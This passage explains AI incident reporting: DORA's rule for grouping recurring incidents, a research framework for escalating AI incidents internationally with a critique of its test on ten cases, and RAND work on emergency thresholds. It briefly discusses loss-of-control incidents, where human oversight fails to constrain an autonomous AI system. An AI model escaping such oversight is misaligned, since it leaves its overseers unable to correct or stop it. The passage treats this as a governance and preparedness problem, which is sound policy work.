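The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, is the EU's law on computer failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a firm must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if

- at least two have occurred within six months,
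- they have the same apparent root cause, and
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident.

All but the smallest firms must check for such groups every month. According to the regulation, recurring incidents can indicate serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risks.

Suppose an AI agent at a payment company issues some duplicate refunds in March and again in July. Each time, the fault affects 6 per cent of the clients who use the service and costs €60,000. An incident in a critical service usually counts as major if it exceeds at least two thresholds, including 10 per cent of clients and €100,000 in costs. Neither incident exceeds either of these thresholds on its own. But if the two had the same cause and affected different clients, together they exceed both, and the company must report them.

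DORA would not have combined the shop's Tuesday incidents, even if the shop were a bank, because the deleted table and the double refunds had different causes. The rule is designed for incidents with a shared cause, so it doesn't cover unrelated incidents that exhaust the same team. When one incident triggers another, the rule applies only if the firm traces both to one root cause.

The reporting form in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) is better than most. For a major incident, it includes the times of occurrence, detection, recovery and final resolution, so a supervisor can calculate the detection delay and the recovery window. Service downtime includes the time a firm needs to catch up on delayed work. But a firm that doesn't know when an incident began may measure its duration from detection, which can leave out most of a silent failure.

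For recurring incidents, the form's data fields record only how many there were and the date and time of the first. Five incidents in one afternoon can therefore look the same as five spread over five months, unless the firm explains the difference in the written description. The form also includes staff costs, but not how many alerts were waiting or how many people were free.

DORA is likely to remain the main source of reports on AI failures at banks. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the AI Act will require financial firms to report only violations of fundamental rights, on top of what they report under DORA.

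### A grouping rule tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues borrowed DORA's idea for their framework, which uses eight criteria to determine whether an AI incident needs an international response. Some incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), go straight to escalation. For others, an assessor checks whether earlier incidents within a set period had the same root cause, which may be a technical cause, a capability of the model, or something in the circumstances of its use. If so, the assessor rates the severity of the whole group on a five-level scale.

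The researchers applied the framework to ten cases. They escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Two of the five would not have been escalated without the grouping rule. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, below the threshold of 4, but the researchers rated the images together at 4 or 5. The other case concerned psychological harm from chatbots. No single conversation would have reached the threshold, but OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

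However, the paper contradicts itself about these two cases. It attributes their escalation to the severity of the group, but also reports that neither reached level 4 in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding categories together. Escalation therefore seems to have depended on the researchers' judgement as well as the grouping rule.

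The test also can't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm, because the researchers chose well-known cases and none was a group of harmless incidents with a common cause. A rule that grouped incidents too readily could overwhelm the international responders it was meant to alert.

Psychological harm from chatbots is also difficult to handle because it has no clear beginning or end. A rule requiring a response whenever such harm exists would require one all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and escalating when the rate rises abnormally above it. This requires data on exposure and an estimate of overdispersion. If the shop averages six incidents a month and sets an alarm at twelve, the Poisson model predicts a false alarm about once every 50 months. If φ is 2 and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed counts,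 the shop would get one about every 14 months.

A single company may not have the data to recognise that incidents are related. If a tool supplier's fault causes one incident at each of thirty companies, each company sees only one failure. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, conclude that rules based on patterns need common definitions and data-sharing agreements. Some patterns may not appear in AI companies' data. For example, intelligence agencies and journalists, rather than developers, uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in their test.

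### Deciding when to declare an emergency

Someone also has to decide in advance what should trigger emergency measures. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. In such an incident, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI system. Developers' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. Detection depended on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

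The RAND researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on how to detect it. They also recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Their July 2025 report predates California's SB 53, but a reporting law doesn't by itself establish when to shut a system down or call for help. Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework that covers containing the system and preparing institutions and infrastructure beforehand.

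A threshold based only on the severity of one incident would leave out response capacity. A company with six free responders may be able to handle an incident that would be an emergency if all six were busy. The larger shop's rule accounts for capacity on a small scale by cutting the agents' tasks when reviewers leave more than ten incidents unopened in a day. A trigger that required confirmed serious harm could also easily have come too late in that shop's burst of 60 incidents, where a complete pause still worked on the evening of day 5 but not a day later.
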